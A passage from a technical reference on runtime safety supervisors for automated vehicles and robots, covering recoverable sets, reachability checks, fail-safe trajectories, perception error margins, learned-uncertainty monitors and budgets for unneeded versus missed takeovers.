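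A small region also makes the supervisor intervene more than necessary. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), switching kept a robot with a learned controller within its safety limit but lowered its average speed. A larger calculated region would have left the learned controller in charge longer. A waiting time of 12.45 seconds after a takeover also kept the fallback in control longer.

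### Calculating reachable states while driving

A supervisor can instead calculate reachable states for its current situation. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated this with test drives of an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The calculation must not omit any possible state, so it encloses the true set in simpler shapes. The excess volume accumulates over time, which can cause unnecessary takeovers.

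Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tried the approach on tenth-scale race cars. Twenty times a second, the supervisor computed boxes enclosing every state the car could reach in the next second if it kept its current command. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, the supervisor repeated the calculation with time steps half as long, to rule out a false alarm. It had 25 milliseconds for the whole process. If the overlap remained, a simple controller that steers towards gaps took over.

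The researchers tested four learned controllers. In 1,440 simulated runs with cones on the track, there were 93 collisions, 53 of them at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second, with the two controllers that had learned by imitation. A real car had no collisions in 80 runs without cones.

However, the learned controllers drove the real car only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings, so the real runs mainly tested the fallback. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so holding a fixed steering angle for a full second usually led into a wall.

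The researchers eliminated the simulated collisions in later runs by lengthening the rule's look-ahead horizon, which they say was necessary because of the simulator's friction model. The obstacle example suggests another reason to examine the horizon. The rule tests whether the present command will cause a collision within one second, not whether the fallback can still prevent one. At a steady 15 metres per second, a car fails that test only when the obstacle is 15 metres away, but it needs 18.75 metres to stop. Triggering a takeover at 22.8 metres would require a horizon of at least 1.52 seconds.

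Musau and colleagues did not verify their fallback either, so they accept that the car could enter a state from which it cannot avoid crashing. The proof covers their reachability calculation but not the complete supervisor.

### Choosing a precomputed set to suit the road ahead

The method that Jäger and colleagues published in October 2026 divides the work between design time and run time. Engineers first sort the possible driving conditions into bins and calculate a recoverable set Rₖ for each bin k. During the drive, the supervisor identifies the bins that might apply before a recovery would be complete, and uses the states that their sets have in common:

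R_now = ∩ Rₖ, over the bins k that might apply

A single set for all conditions would have to lie within every Rₖ. R_now is at least as large as that set, and usually larger, so the driving function can keep control for longer.

The researchers tested the method on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path along a pavement. The bins were ranges of path curvature, because a robot that has drifted to one side may be able to recover before a left-hand bend but not before a right-hand one. Calculating the sets took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. On the robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

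The robot had two versions of the fallback, one that returned to the path quickly and a slower one with a larger recoverable set. The supervisor took over only if neither could recover. In simulation, adding the slower version gave the driving function a little more freedom, increasing the average distance from the path at takeover from 0.39 to 0.44 metres.

To test the takeover, the researchers reversed the driving controller's steering. The supervisor predicted the robot's state a short time ahead and switched if that state was not recoverable. The results depended heavily on how far ahead it looked:

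| Test | Look-ahead (s) | Largest distance from path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the equations used in the proof | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Simulation with wheel slip | 0.05 | 3.28 |
| Real robot | 0.05 | 11.44 |
| Real robot | 0.5 | 1.11 |
| Real robot | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The proof was correct for its equations, but those equations omitted wheel slip and motor delays. A longer look-ahead compensated, but the researchers found the length they needed by experiment, so the proof no longer establishes that the real robot will stay within 1 metre. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the offline calculation.

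They then gave the robot a neural network trained to imitate a human operator and set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban test track, the supervisor took over once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Three runs show that the method can work with a learned controller, but they provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Keeping a verified way out

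The supervisor does not have to describe the whole recoverable set, because the vehicle only ever needs one proven way to safety from its present state. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, store such a *fail-safe trajectory* and replace it only after verifying a new one. Each planning cycle works as follows:

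1. The driving function proposes an intended path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier calculates all the space that the other road users could occupy if they move legally.
3. It finds the *time to react*, the last moment on the intended path at which a collision-free escape is guaranteed to exist.
4. It plans a fail-safe trajectory from that moment to a state that will remain safe indefinitely, such as standstill in a suitable place.
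5. If every step succeeds, the vehicle may follow the intended path until the time to react. Otherwise, it continues on the last verified path and, if no new one arrives in time, follows the stored fail-safe trajectory.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the underlying argument as an induction. The vehicle starts with a verified fallback and keeps it until it has verified another, so it always has one.

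Suppose the car in the obstacle example plans every 0.1 seconds, and each plan holds 15 metres per second for 0.2 seconds before braking. At a gap of 22 metres, the plan passes because the car would stop 25 centimetres short of the obstacle. At the next cycle the gap is 20.5 metres, and a new plan to hold speed for another 0.2 seconds fails. The car therefore keeps the previous plan, starts braking 0.1 seconds later and stops 25 centimetres from the obstacle.

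Here the supervisor takes control when there is no newly verified plan. The car therefore brakes the same way whether the driving function proposes a dangerous path, responds too late or crashes. It also doesn't need the extra metre for sudden acceleration, because it carries out only verified movements. This holds only if the steering and speed controls follow the verified path closely enough.

Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series, including some tests with randomly generated steering and acceleration commands. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to critical urban situations. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an announcement by the Technical University of Munich, Althoff reports that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations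 of everyday traffic. This is encouraging because a verifier that considers every legal movement could easily reject most plans on a busy street.

The fallback's braking rate affects how often that happens. *Tackling Occlusions* uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between comfort and caution. Stopping from 15 metres per second takes 3.75 seconds at that rate, compared with 2.5 seconds at 6 metres per second squared. The space that other road users might occupy keeps growing during the extra time, so the verifier rejects more plans.

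Researchers differ on which component should plan the fail-safe trajectory. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour to supply one along with its normal plan, and a verifier checks it against worst-case predictions. Pek and Althoff do not use machine learning for fail-safe trajectories, because the planner must meet strict time limits and be auditable. A developer could let a learned function propose the trajectory as long as an independent verifier checks it, since the vehicle would keep the previous trajectory if the verifier rejected a bad proposal.

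The guarantee covers only the movements that the verifier considers. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, but their own method mostly assumes that other road users obey the law. The method can adjust its prediction for a road user who has already broken a rule. The contingency-planning review warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre could cause a collision when other drivers do not comply, for example when a car brakes hard in front of a tailgater.

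### Looking beyond collisions

A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still ruin the trip. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add this possibility to the takeover rule. Their *mission* consists of required checkpoints, a destination, restricted areas and a limited fuel budget. If S_p contains the states that meet limits on collision distance, time to collision and distance from the road edge, and S_m contains those from which the mission is still possible, the admissible set is:

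A = S_p ∩ S_m

The supervisor predicts H steps ahead and rejects a command if any predicted state lies outside A. A fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

In simulation, the researchers introduced faults such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Without a supervisor, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. A Simplex supervisor that considered only driving safety also reached 44% and detected none of the mission faults. The mission-level supervisor raised the success rate to 73%. In a smaller test with a learned controller, success rose from 28% to 75%.

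The success rate rose from 52% at H = 1 to 72% at H = 4, but looking further ahead improved it very little. The supervisor rejected 1% of acceptable commands at H = 1, 8% at H = 4, 11% at H = 6 and 2% at H = 8. This irregular pattern suggests that the sample was too small to show how the horizon affects unneeded takeovers.

The supervisor failed in 30 missions. In all 30, the fallback took control but could not save the mission, and in 24 the car also violated a driving-safety limit. The rule tests whether the predicted states are admissible, but not whether the fallback can keep them admissible. Better fault detection alone would therefore not have prevented most of these failures.

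A missed checkpoint is not dangerous in itself, and an emergency stop to prevent one could create a hazard. A developer should give the safety supervisor only the mission conditions that affect safety, such as having enough charge to reach a place where the car can stop. The driving function or a route planner can handle the others.

### Learned estimates of the recoverable set

Neural networks can approximate recoverable sets that have too many variables to compute on a grid. The contingency-planning review describes networks trained to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi solution and others trained as barrier functions. Researchers have begun to verify such functions formally, but the review describes certifying them for safety-critical vehicles as an open problem. Nesti and colleagues advise certifying a network before using it in a monitor.

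If the network wrongly classifies a state as one the fallback can recover from, the supervisor may act too late. A developer could limit this danger by using the learned estimate only to make takeovers earlier, so that the driving function keeps control only while the state is in both the learned set and a smaller, proven set. This would preserve the proof but give up the main benefit of the larger learned set, which is to allow later takeovers.

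### Comparison with safe distance and risk

| Criterion | What it assumes | What the supervisor computes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance (RSS) | A response time, limits on acceleration and braking, and rules for other road users | A formula for each nearby road user | The proper response avoids a collision in the encounters that the formulas cover |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of each harmful event | The total predicted risk | Estimated risk stays below the limit, which matters only if the estimates match real rates of harm |
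| Recoverable set | A model of the vehicle and fallback, and limits on what the driving function and other road users can do | Whether every state reachable before the fallback acts is recoverable | The fallback can keep the vehicle safe whatever the driving function does within those limits |

The safe-distance formula describes a recoverable set simple enough to write by hand. If the lead car's speed is zero, the same-lane formula gives the same 22.8 metres as the obstacle example. For ordinary following, a developer gains little by replacing the formula with a reachability calculation. On a bend, or when the fallback has to steer, a stored fail-safe trajectory is more useful because it can include both steering and braking.

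Neither approach works well when almost any movement by another road user is physically possible. A pedestrian at the kerb could step out at any moment, so a rule that accounted for that possibility would keep the car from passing at normal speed. The developer must either assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, as RSS does on roads where cars have priority, or estimate how likely the pedestrian is to step out and accept some risk.

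## Allowing for errors in what the supervisor perceives

A developer writes a takeover rule in terms of true gaps and speeds, but the supervisor has only its sensors' estimates of them. A rule that is correct for the true values can therefore fail when the estimates are wrong.

In the stopping example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second must switch to its fallback before the gap to an obstacle falls below 22.8 metres. Suppose the sensor reports every gap as 1.5 metres too long. When the supervisor reads 22.8 metres, the true gap is 21.3 metres. If the driving function accelerates before the brakes come on, which the rule allows for, the car hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h.

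### Adding a margin for measurement error

If the developer knows the largest possible errors, the rule can allow for them. Suppose the position error is at most 1.5 metres and the speed error at most 0.5 metres per second:

1. The car may really be travelling at 15.5 metres per second, so it covers up to 3.1 metres before the brakes come on.
2. Acceleration during this delay adds a few centimetres and raises the speed to 15.9 metres per second.
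3. Braking from that speed takes 21.1 metres, which brings the total to 24.2.
4. The obstacle may be 1.5 metres closer than it appears, so the supervisor must take over at a measured gap of 25.7 metres.

The same idea extends the general rule for recoverable sets. Let x̂ be the estimated state and E(x̂) the set of all true states that could have produced that estimate. The rule becomes:

take over at x̂ unless Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R for every x in E(x̂)

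The guarantee holds only if E(x̂) contains the true state. Sensor makers often state a typical error instead of a maximum. If position errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, about one measurement in 740 would overstate the gap by more than 1.5 metres. With ten independent measurements a second, this would happen about every 74 seconds, but it would matter only when the car was close to the threshold.

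Only overestimates of distance are dangerous. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perception Simplex* that an overestimate invalidates any safety decision based on the distance, while an underestimate makes the car brake too early. In their tests, they allowed an overestimate of 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance, or about 1.4 metres at 25.7 metres.

Old data have the same effect as a position error. At 15 metres per second, a measurement that is 0.1 seconds old overstates the gap by 1.5 metres. If the supervisor first detects the obstacle at 15 metres and takes over immediately, the car still travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at 32 km/h.

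No margin, however large, helps with an obstacle that the supervisor does not detect at all.

Errors in another car's speed are also hard to catch. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tests a monitor that checks whether the objects reported to an RSS system are physically plausible. The monitor reliably detected permanent speed errors only above 6 metres per second. It detected brief errors above 2 metres per second, because a sudden jump in speed implies an impossible acceleration. In the earlier example of two cars at 25 metres per second, the RSS distance is 58 metres. If the lead car is really travelling at 19 metres per second, the correct distance is 75 metres. A permanent error small enough to escape the monitor could therefore make the calculated distance nearly 17 metres too short.

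Which perception errors matter most depends on the scenario. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian on an urban road. The size of the position error had little effect on safety, but in one version of the scenario the car became less safe as it lost track of the pedestrian more often. In another version, the system failed even with little or no position error, so that result can't be used to determine how much accuracy a supervisor needs. A developer should therefore test lost and late detections separately instead of relying on an average position error.

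### Sharing perception or separating it

The supervisor can use the driving function's list of detected objects or its own sensors and detection software. Sharing the list is cheaper, and the learned perception usually recognises more. But with a shared list, if the network misses a stationary lorry, the driving function does not brake and the supervisor does not take over.

A supervisor that uses separate software to process the same sensor's data avoids the network's errors but not the sensor's. Dirt on a shared camera can blind both the supervisor and the driving function. Separate sensors of the same type still share some weaknesses, such as cameras' sensitivity to glare. A different type of sensor helps most, although heavy fog can degrade cameras and laser scanners together.

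Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, describe an intermediate design called Certified Control. The driving function must submit evidence with each action, such as laser measurements, and a simple supervisor checks that evidence before allowing the action. The supervisor doesn't have to find the evidence itself, which is the harder task.

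A supervisor with its own perception does not need to understand the whole scene. Bansal, Kim and colleagues show that a vehicle can avoid a collision if it knows the distance to an obstacle, within a known error, and the line on the road that it must not cross. It does not need to know whether the obstacle is a car, a person or a fallen tree. Algorithms that engineers can analyse are able to do this smaller task.

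### What verifiable obstacle detection guarantees

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a conventional algorithm that finds obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The scanner sends out a vertical column of beams in each direction. Starting from the lowest beam, the algorithm calculates the slope between the points hit by neighbouring beams. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

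Because this is geometry, the researchers could prove which obstacles the algorithm must detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if:

y ≥ ax + b

The constants a and b depend on the scanner and how it is mounted. The result holds under three constraints:

- The beams must return from the first solid surface they meet, which fog, smoke or a highly absorbent surface can prevent.
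- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for one scanner.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. For the same scanner, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, which other sensors would have to cover.

*Perception Simplex* builds a supervisor on this detector. The supervisor compares its own obstacles with those the driving function has detected. If the driving function has missed one and the car could collide with it, the supervisor brakes. The guarantee also requires the car to stay below a maximum speed:

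v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In this formula, a is the braking rate, L is the delay, and D is the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. In the researchers' simulation, the car braked at 7.5 metres per second squared and had to detect obstacles 75 centimetres high. The limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h), which implies that D was about 21 metres, even though the scanner's range was 100 metres. For the car in the stopping example, which has weaker brakes and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the same D gives a limit of 14.8 metres per second, slightly below the car's speed of 15.

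Weather can lower the limit much further. The researchers estimate that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With a range of 10 metres, the car in the stopping example could travel at no more than 35 km/h, and with a range of 1 metre, no more than 9 km/h. The supervisor therefore needs a reliable measure of visibility, which the researchers leave to other work.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a collision risk and met the constraints. An automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of these. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or offset from it, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into pieces.

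There were no misses in 7,565 cases, but this is weaker evidence than it would normally be for a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500. The cases are not independent, because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames, and none was in rain or fog. The proof is stronger evidence, but it covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the later steps that group points into objects and remove false detections.

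The researchers then ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. They compared runs in which the driving function missed the vehicle with runs in which the car braked from the start. The outcomes were the same below the speed limit, but above it the supervisor allowed more collisions than braking from the start did. The speed limit was based on a computing delay of 10 milliseconds, but the supervisor's detector took up to 38 milliseconds and its remaining checks up to 10. Using 48 milliseconds would lower the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second, but the calculation for a real car would also need to allow for its brakes.

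The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a car that pulls out of a side road. It also applies only to objects that the driving function missed. If a deer jumps into the road and the driving function detects it, the supervisor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. The researchers defend this by arguing that swerving or braking could cause a worse crash, and that their supervisor cannot assess that risk.

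This is a serious gap for a learned driving function. The motorway failure at the start of this reference could occur even if the network detected the car in front perfectly but did not brake. Bansal and colleagues chose missed obstacles because these recurred in the four fatal crashes they reviewed, all of which had public investigation reports. A developer who also wants to cover bad decisions could drop the comparison and apply the takeover rule to every obstacle the supervisor detects, but the supervisor's false detections would then cause takeovers more often.

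### When the supervisor may use a learned output

Perception Simplex treats every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's own lane, so it often stops for objects that the car would pass safely. Knowing where the lanes are would help, but the best lane detector is usually part of the learned system. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove when a supervisor may use output from the learned system.

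They draw the software as a graph in which arrows show how errors can spread from one function to another. Suppose the supervisor protects against failures of the learned obstacle detector:

- It may use a function with no path to or from that detector, such as lane detection. If only the obstacle detector fails, the original guarantee still holds.
- It may not use a function that feeds the detector, such as an image-processing step, because one error could then mislead both the detector and the supervisor.
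- The proof does not cover functions that depend on the detector, so the researchers exclude them.

When the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together, a supervisor that uses the detected lanes is less safe than a fully separate one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error also misleads the supervisor. The probability of unsafe driving is then f₁ with a fully separate supervisor and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with one that uses the lanes. If f₁ and f₂ are 0.5 and f₃ is 0.2, the probability is 50% with the separate supervisor, 55% with the one that uses the lanes, and 75% with no supervisor.

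The proof does not address how often the two functions fail together, and whether this increase is acceptable depends on that. Independence here means only that neither function uses the other's output. Two outputs of the same network can meet that definition even if a blinded camera corrupts both. The supervisor might then mistakenly locate an obstacle in the next lane and not brake for it. A developer would need to measure joint failures before assuming that the 55% is rare.

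The researchers tested the design in a simulator without other traffic. They made the driving function ignore a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the driving function crashed in all ten runs without a supervisor, and neither supervisor allowed a collision. With the obstacle close by in the next lane, the supervisor without lane information completed one route in ten. The supervisor with lane information completed seven, and it released the throttle for nearby obstacles instead of braking hard.

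Bansal and colleagues also let the supervisor report an obstacle to the driving function and request a new plan before braking. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. This works only if the driving function can accept the obstacle as a constraint and replan in time, which the end-to-end model in the first simulation could not do.

### Two designs from 2026

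*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a car with a complete perception path that uses no machine learning. It groups laser points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car normally relies on several learned models, and two monitors determine when it should stop using them.

The *function monitor* compares the models' lists of objects. It checks only objects inside a safe zone, which grows with the car's speed and follows its steering, so a disagreement about a distant parked car is ignored. If the models differ by more than a set amount in an object's type, distance or size, the monitor excludes the inconsistent model or stops the car. The *anomaly monitor* looks for scenes unlike the training data and is meant to switch the car to the non-learned path. This monitor also uses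 neural networks, so only the fallback perception works without them.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box in the road with a poster of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, and the LiDAR model assigned it no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the car made an emergency stop. To test the anomaly monitor, they had a person lie in the road. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped.

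These tests show that both monitors can trigger a stop in a real car. They give no rates of missed or unneeded takeovers. The design's main purpose is to switch to the non-learned path, but the researchers did not test that switch. With only two models, no majority can settle a disagreement, so stopping is the only cautious response.

The *neuro-symbolic guard* in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It reads the learned system's own detected objects, map of the scene and planned path, along with radar measurements. It then applies five handwritten rules, covering obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns, to set limits on throttle, brake and steering. The guard works as a filter, replacing any command that breaks a limit with the nearest permitted one.

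The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance, but only for objects near the driving function's planned path. This avoids braking for cars parked at the kerb. One check combines camera detections with radar speeds, and another uses radar alone to find solid objects that the network may not recognise. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, and the radar-only check caught the mistake.

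The researchers ran the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated hazards that appear once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones:

| Result | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, unfamiliar version | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success rate, familiar version | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
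| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Infractions for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved two types of collision but increased delay. Timeouts also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks, because the success figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves.

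Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that the guard's corrections are safe only if the hazard is perceived correctly. The radar makes the guard partly independent of the network, but the guard cannot detect a red light that the network has missed. It also uses the network's path to determine which obstacles matter. Their experiment does not separate the radar's contribution from that of the rules, so a developer cannot tell how well the guard would work on the network's outputs alone.

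The evidence for reducing crashes is much better for the guard than for the cage, but the cage would better handle a complete failure of learned perception if its untested switch works. The guard's design alone is not enough for a supervisor that must take control from an untrusted network. A developer could combine the guard's explicit rules with a separate obstacle detector like the one in Perception Simplex.

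### Signals from the learned function itself

A learned function can also produce warning signals before its mistakes affect the gap or speed. One is *unfamiliarity*, a measure of how much an input differs from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Another is *stated uncertainty*, the network's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A third is *disagreement* between models, as in the cage. None of these scores measures danger, so a rule such as "take over if unfamiliarity exceeds 0.8" would not respond to danger itself.

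The tests with the person lying in the car park show why. After the first test, Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model with the recorded data. In the second test, the model recognised the person, and the anomaly monitor no longer raised an alarm or stopped the car. The person was in as much danger as before, but the driving function could now be expected to respond, and only a rule based on distance would have checked that it did.

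An unfamiliar input is not even a reliable sign that the network is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions. They show that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that training data often contain examples that the network gets wrong. A monitor that accepts every familiar input would accept those errors too.

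The network's internal signals can also look normal when it is wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares a detector with a separate, general-purpose vision model to predict when the detector will miss people. In aviation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes inputs that look valid and produce a confident answer even though the network has not found the features it needs. The paper proposes checking for those features directly and discarding the answer if they are absent.

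Results for driving are mixed. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. On one set of 15 unsafe paths, one version of a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs flagged 1 path and another flagged 2. Monitors that checked whether the path matched the written reasoning flagged 7 to 10, depending on which model acted as judge. But false alarms were common, and some unsafe paths matched their reasoning. This can happen when a model wrongly reasons that the road is clear and drives on toward a stopped car.

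### Turning a score into a takeover condition

Before using a score, a developer has to *calibrate* it, which means measuring how often the function is wrong at each value. This requires labelled recordings that were not used to build the monitor. Suppose the detector missed a relevant object in 30 of 2,000 frames with an uncertainty between 0.8 and 0.9. A score in that range then indicates a miss rate of about 1.5% in conditions like those in the recordings. If the recordings contain no snow, the miss rate in snow could be quite different for the same score.

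Even a calibrated score does not measure how serious an error would be. A 1.5% chance of missing a pedestrian matters far more at 50 km/h beside a school than at walking pace in an empty yard. The supervisor needs to combine the score with speed, distance and the likely severity of a crash.

One option is to widen the safety margin instead of taking over. *Multi-Uncertainty Aware Autonomous Cooperative Planning* (2024) increases the distance to another vehicle when the detector's confidence in its position is low. In the stopping example, the supervisor could allow 3 metres of position error instead of 1.5 when confidence fell, which would increase the takeover gap from 25.7 to 27.2 metres. This works only for objects that the detector has found, so it still doesn't help with those it has missed.

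A learned component's uncertainty can also affect the other numbers in a safe-distance formula. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) uses the RSS distance as its example, with the lead car's maximum braking calculated from the road's grip. If the component can only narrow that maximum to between 6 and 8 metres per second squared, a cautious supervisor must assume 8, which increases the required gap at 25 metres per second from 45 metres to 58.

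*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) divides the ODD into small regions, such as a dry, flat road, and proves the RSS rule for each one with fixed limits. This keeps probabilities out of the formula and makes the proof simpler. The remaining uncertainty is the chance that the car has selected the wrong region, for example by mistaking black ice for a dry road.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the network's uncertainty with the ODD. Their example is a valet-parking system whose object detector must find pedestrians. The method has four steps:

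1. Engineers identify a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden by an object, and draw a fault tree of the events that could cause it.
2. They link each event to measurable conditions in the ODD, such as rain, fog, lighting and speed.
3. They convert the tree into a *Bayesian network*, a graph that states how the probability of each event depends on its causes. They add the detector's uncertainty, the coverage of its training data and the adequacy of its tests. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations can refine them.
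4. While the car drives, the software enters the current conditions and calculates a confidence score.

To estimate the detector's uncertainty, they run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector fails if rain hides a pedestrian or if the network misjudges the image. The first has a probability of 2% in rain, and the second has a probability of 3% when the network is uncertain. If the two are independent, the detector fails with a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%. On a dry day with a confident network, the probabilities might be 0.1% and 0.5%, which combine to 0.6%. A threshold on the combined probability makes more sense than one on the network's uncertainty, because it reflects difficult conditions that may not raise that uncertainty.

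The researchers showed in a simulator that the score changes with the weather, but they did not measure whether it predicted missed pedestrians or prevented collisions. They also gave no score at which a supervisor should take over. Their example of refining the ODD from simulations shows why experts need to check the result. In heavy rain at more than 57 km/h, one learned rule permits driving when visibility is below 2.6 kilometres but forbids it when visibility is better.

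## Limiting unneeded takeovers without missing needed ones

Every margin a developer adds for perception errors makes the supervisor take over earlier, and so more often when the driving function is behaving safely. In the stopping example, the takeover gap grew from 22.8 to 25.7 metres. The supervisor would now take control from a sound driving function that was about to brake at 24 metres.

### Why unneeded braking is dangerous

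NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports an investigation into sudden braking by Zoox's automated vehicles. The agency found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox describes two of them, both from April 2024. In Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcycle came up fast behind another test vehicle, whose software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard. The motorcycle then hit the vehicle.

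Zoox recalled the software, although it argued that neither problem was a defect because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. The driving function braked in these cases, but a supervisor that braked as hard would create the same danger.

A fallback that brakes more gently makes each unneeded takeover safer but causes more of them. Suppose two cars travel 25 metres apart at 25 metres per second, and a supervisor in the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared for no reason. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The cars collide at a closing speed of 32 km/h. If the fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead and the driver behind responds as before, a gap of 13.5 metres is enough to avoid a collision. But the RSS distance for the front car's own supervisor then rises from 30 to 58 metres, so it takes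 over more often.

### How rare false alarms must be

Suppose a driving function makes one dangerous error per 10,000 hours. The supervisor checks it ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. That gives 0.036 false alarms an hour, or about one unneeded takeover every 28 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the supervisor would make about 360 unneeded takeovers and one needed one.

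If each needed takeover prevents a crash, and one unneeded takeover in 360 causes an equally serious one, the supervisor brings no net benefit. To get one unneeded takeover per needed one, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm chance to about 3 in a billion per check.

This calculation assumes that checks are independent, so a false alarm at one check doesn't make another more likely at the next. In practice, a metal plate that looks like an obstacle will usually still look like one a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm lasts ten checks on average, the same one-in-a-million chance produces one episode every 278 hours, and 36 unneeded takeovers for each needed one. There are fewer unneeded takeovers, but repeating the check is less effective at preventing them. False alarms can also cluster by place. If every car in a fleet brakes for the same metal plate, that stretch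 of road is very dangerous even if the average false-alarm rate is low.

A developer can derive an acceptable rate from a risk budget. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They treat unneeded braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. For a hazard that can arise at any time during a driving situation, they calculate:

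injury rate = share of time in the situation × rate of the wrong behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car follows closely 30% of the time, that 5% of unneeded hard stops cause a collision when it does, and that one such collision in 1,000 is fatal. If the developer allows one death per billion hours from this cause, unneeded hard stops may occur at most once every 15,000 hours. A rate of one every 28 hours would be about 540 times that limit.

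The same kind of budget limits missed takeovers. In an illustrative example from Werling and colleagues, a car partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. If the system does not react, a collision is certain, and 10% of these collisions are fatal. With the same budget of one death per billion hours, the system may miss at most 5 such cars in 10 million. If no threshold meets both limits, the supervisor needs better information or a better way to use the information it already has.

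### When the monitor sees less precisely than the commander

An unneeded takeover can occur even when both channels are working as designed. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, analyse one way this happens and prove that a remedy works in an abstract model. The report accompanies their 2020 conference paper, *Systematic False Positive Mitigation in Safe Automated Driving Systems*. They call the driving function the commander. In the design they start from:

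1. The commander detects objects, works out the free space in which it can drive without a collision, and plans a trajectory through it.
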